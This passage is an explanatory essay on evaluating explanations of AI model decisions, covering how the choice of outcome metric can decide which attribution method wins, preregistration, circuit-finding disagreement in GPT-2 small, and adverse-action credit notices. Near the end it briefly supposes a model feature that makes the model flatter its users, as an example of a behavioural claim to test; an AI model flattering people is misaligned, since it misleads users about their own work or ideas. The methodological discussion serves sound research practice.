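The original notice isn't false, however, because correcting both factors it names would lower the log-odds by 5.5 and reverse the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) defines an explanation of a decision as a set of features, all of them necessary, whose change would reverse the decision. This applicant has three such explanations: credit history alone, credit use alone, and missed payments together with inquiries.

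The law doesn't specify which one to report. Official guidance requires accurate reasons but doesn't require lenders to describe how each factor affected the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notices are also meant to help people correct errors and improve their applications, which is a reason to report factors that would make a large difference if corrected.

But they don't conclude that lenders should always rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

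### Can researchers choose the outcome that favours their method?

If the right outcome depends on the claim, a researcher could wait for the results and then choose the claim that suits them. In the earlier example with three inputs, method A did best on logit difference, B on probability and C on label flips, so three teams could each publish a different best method from the same nine removals.

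Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed that test settings other than the outcome can change which explanation method comes first. They compared three attribution methods for image classifiers under 18 combinations of commonly used settings, varying the number of pixels removed at each step, what replaced them, and whether to normalise the attributions. On a set of chest X-rays, each method came first under some combination. On ImageNet, the same method came first even under the settings they chose to favour the others, although it had the worst average rank over all 18 combinations. They didn't vary the outcome, which is another setting researchers can choose.

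One remedy is to choose the outcome before running the test. *Rigor in AI* (2025) notes that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan in advance, makes them set their measures of success before they start. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate explanations, the preregistered rule for one experiment required a disagreement of at least 0.25 and a p-value below 0.05. The researchers recorded the result as "not shown" and did not change the rule.

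AI research venues did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) reviewed the practice. Preregistration also can't stop a researcher from secretly running the test first. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes deception riskier. More fundamentally, an outcome chosen in advance can still be the wrong one for testing the claim.

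Researchers must also choose the other settings, even when the outcome is fixed. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, which Mahale converted into a standard statement about its size and its main location in the model. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

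The evaluation metric mattered more than any other setting, but using the same metric throughout lowered the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. The four metrics were KL divergence, logit difference, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so some of that reduction may come from fixing the intervention rather than the outcome. Comparing only circuits of equal size lowered the disagreement much more, to 27.5 per cent. The study covers one small model and one task.

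Researchers can also report several outcomes from the same runs. The difficulty is how to combine them. For test settings, Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each method's rank over all the reasonable options. This works less well for outcomes, because the choice of which ones to include can decide the winner. These are the mean ranks for the three-input example, with ties sharing a rank:

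| Outcomes included | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference and label flips | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 | A |
| Logit difference, probability and label flips | 2.17 | 1.83 | 2.00 | B |
| Probability and label flips | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 | C |

Adding log-probability and KL divergence to the average would help B further, since both rank the methods as probability does here. Reporting the results separately is more informative than averaging them, because a reader who wants to know about decisions can look at the flips.

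The third reply is to state the claim. A researcher can still choose a convenient claim, but a favorable result then supports only that claim. "Method A finds the words that most reduce the logit difference" is much narrower than "method A is the most faithful", and readers can judge whether it answers their question. Preregistering the claim also prevents the researcher from changing it to match the results.

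Papers usually give too little detail about what an explanation claims. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. The first item is the output being explained, such as a logit, a probability or a loss, and another is at least one measure of faithfulness. They also advise researchers to check that two methods explain the same output before reporting that the methods disagree.

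But readers can't tell from a test's name which outcome it measures. One of their model reports gives an insertion score of 0.74 for an explanation of a logit but doesn't specify whether the test measured the logit or the probability.

### Which outcomes fit which claims

Shanklin and colleagues' analysis covers attributions and selected features for a fixed model. The same reasoning seems to apply to circuits, steering and written explanations, but their framework doesn't formally include interventions on the model itself.

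Logit difference suits a claim about the mechanism behind an answer, such as that an attention head favours "Mary" over "John", because the contributions of a model's components roughly add up on that scale. But the result applies only to those two names. KL divergence better suits a claim that a circuit reproduces everything the model does on the task, although it can't show whether a component supports or suppresses an answer.

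The size and direction of a feature's effect need separate tests, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) provides both for internal features. The first test correlates the absolute attribution scores with the absolute effects of steering or ablation. The second keeps the signs, so it checks whether a feature with a positive score raises the output.

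No output measure can prove a claim about mechanism, because two different mechanisms can produce the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) avoids this problem by giving up the search for one true algorithm and treating explanations as simplified models fitted for a stated task. Researchers who want the true algorithm also need evidence from inside the model.

The probability of the original answer is the right outcome for testing claims about confidence, especially when the consequences are proportional to that probability. If a lender loses $10,000 on each default, the expected loss on the example's applicant is about $8,900. Correcting the inquiries would reduce it to about $4,000. The fall of 2.5 in log-odds can't be converted to a change in expected loss without the starting probability. But these amounts are only as accurate as the model's probabilities, and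 recalibrating the model would change them. When the model is nearly certain, large changes in the evidence also barely change the probability, so log-odds are more informative.

When an explanation is meant to show why a system made a decision, the tester should apply the system's real decision rule and check whether the decision changes. That rule may involve more than the model's top answer. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* gives the example of a lender that accepts a fairly high risk of default because the interest rate is high.

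This match is limited because many changes leave the decision as it was. If the applicant were 6 above the threshold instead of 3.5, no single correction would reverse the refusal, and all four factors would tie. The tester would then have to try combinations. Correcting both missed payments and inquiries would not be enough, but correcting either of them together with credit history or credit use would reverse the refusal.

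A claim about behaviour, such as that a feature makes a model flatter its users, is about what the model writes, so the tester has to generate text and score it, preferably with several responses to each prompt if the model samples its words. Next-token probabilities can reveal an effect too small to change the text, but they can't show that the flattery appears in a full response. Errors by the judge scoring the text and differences between prompts limit what the scores can show.
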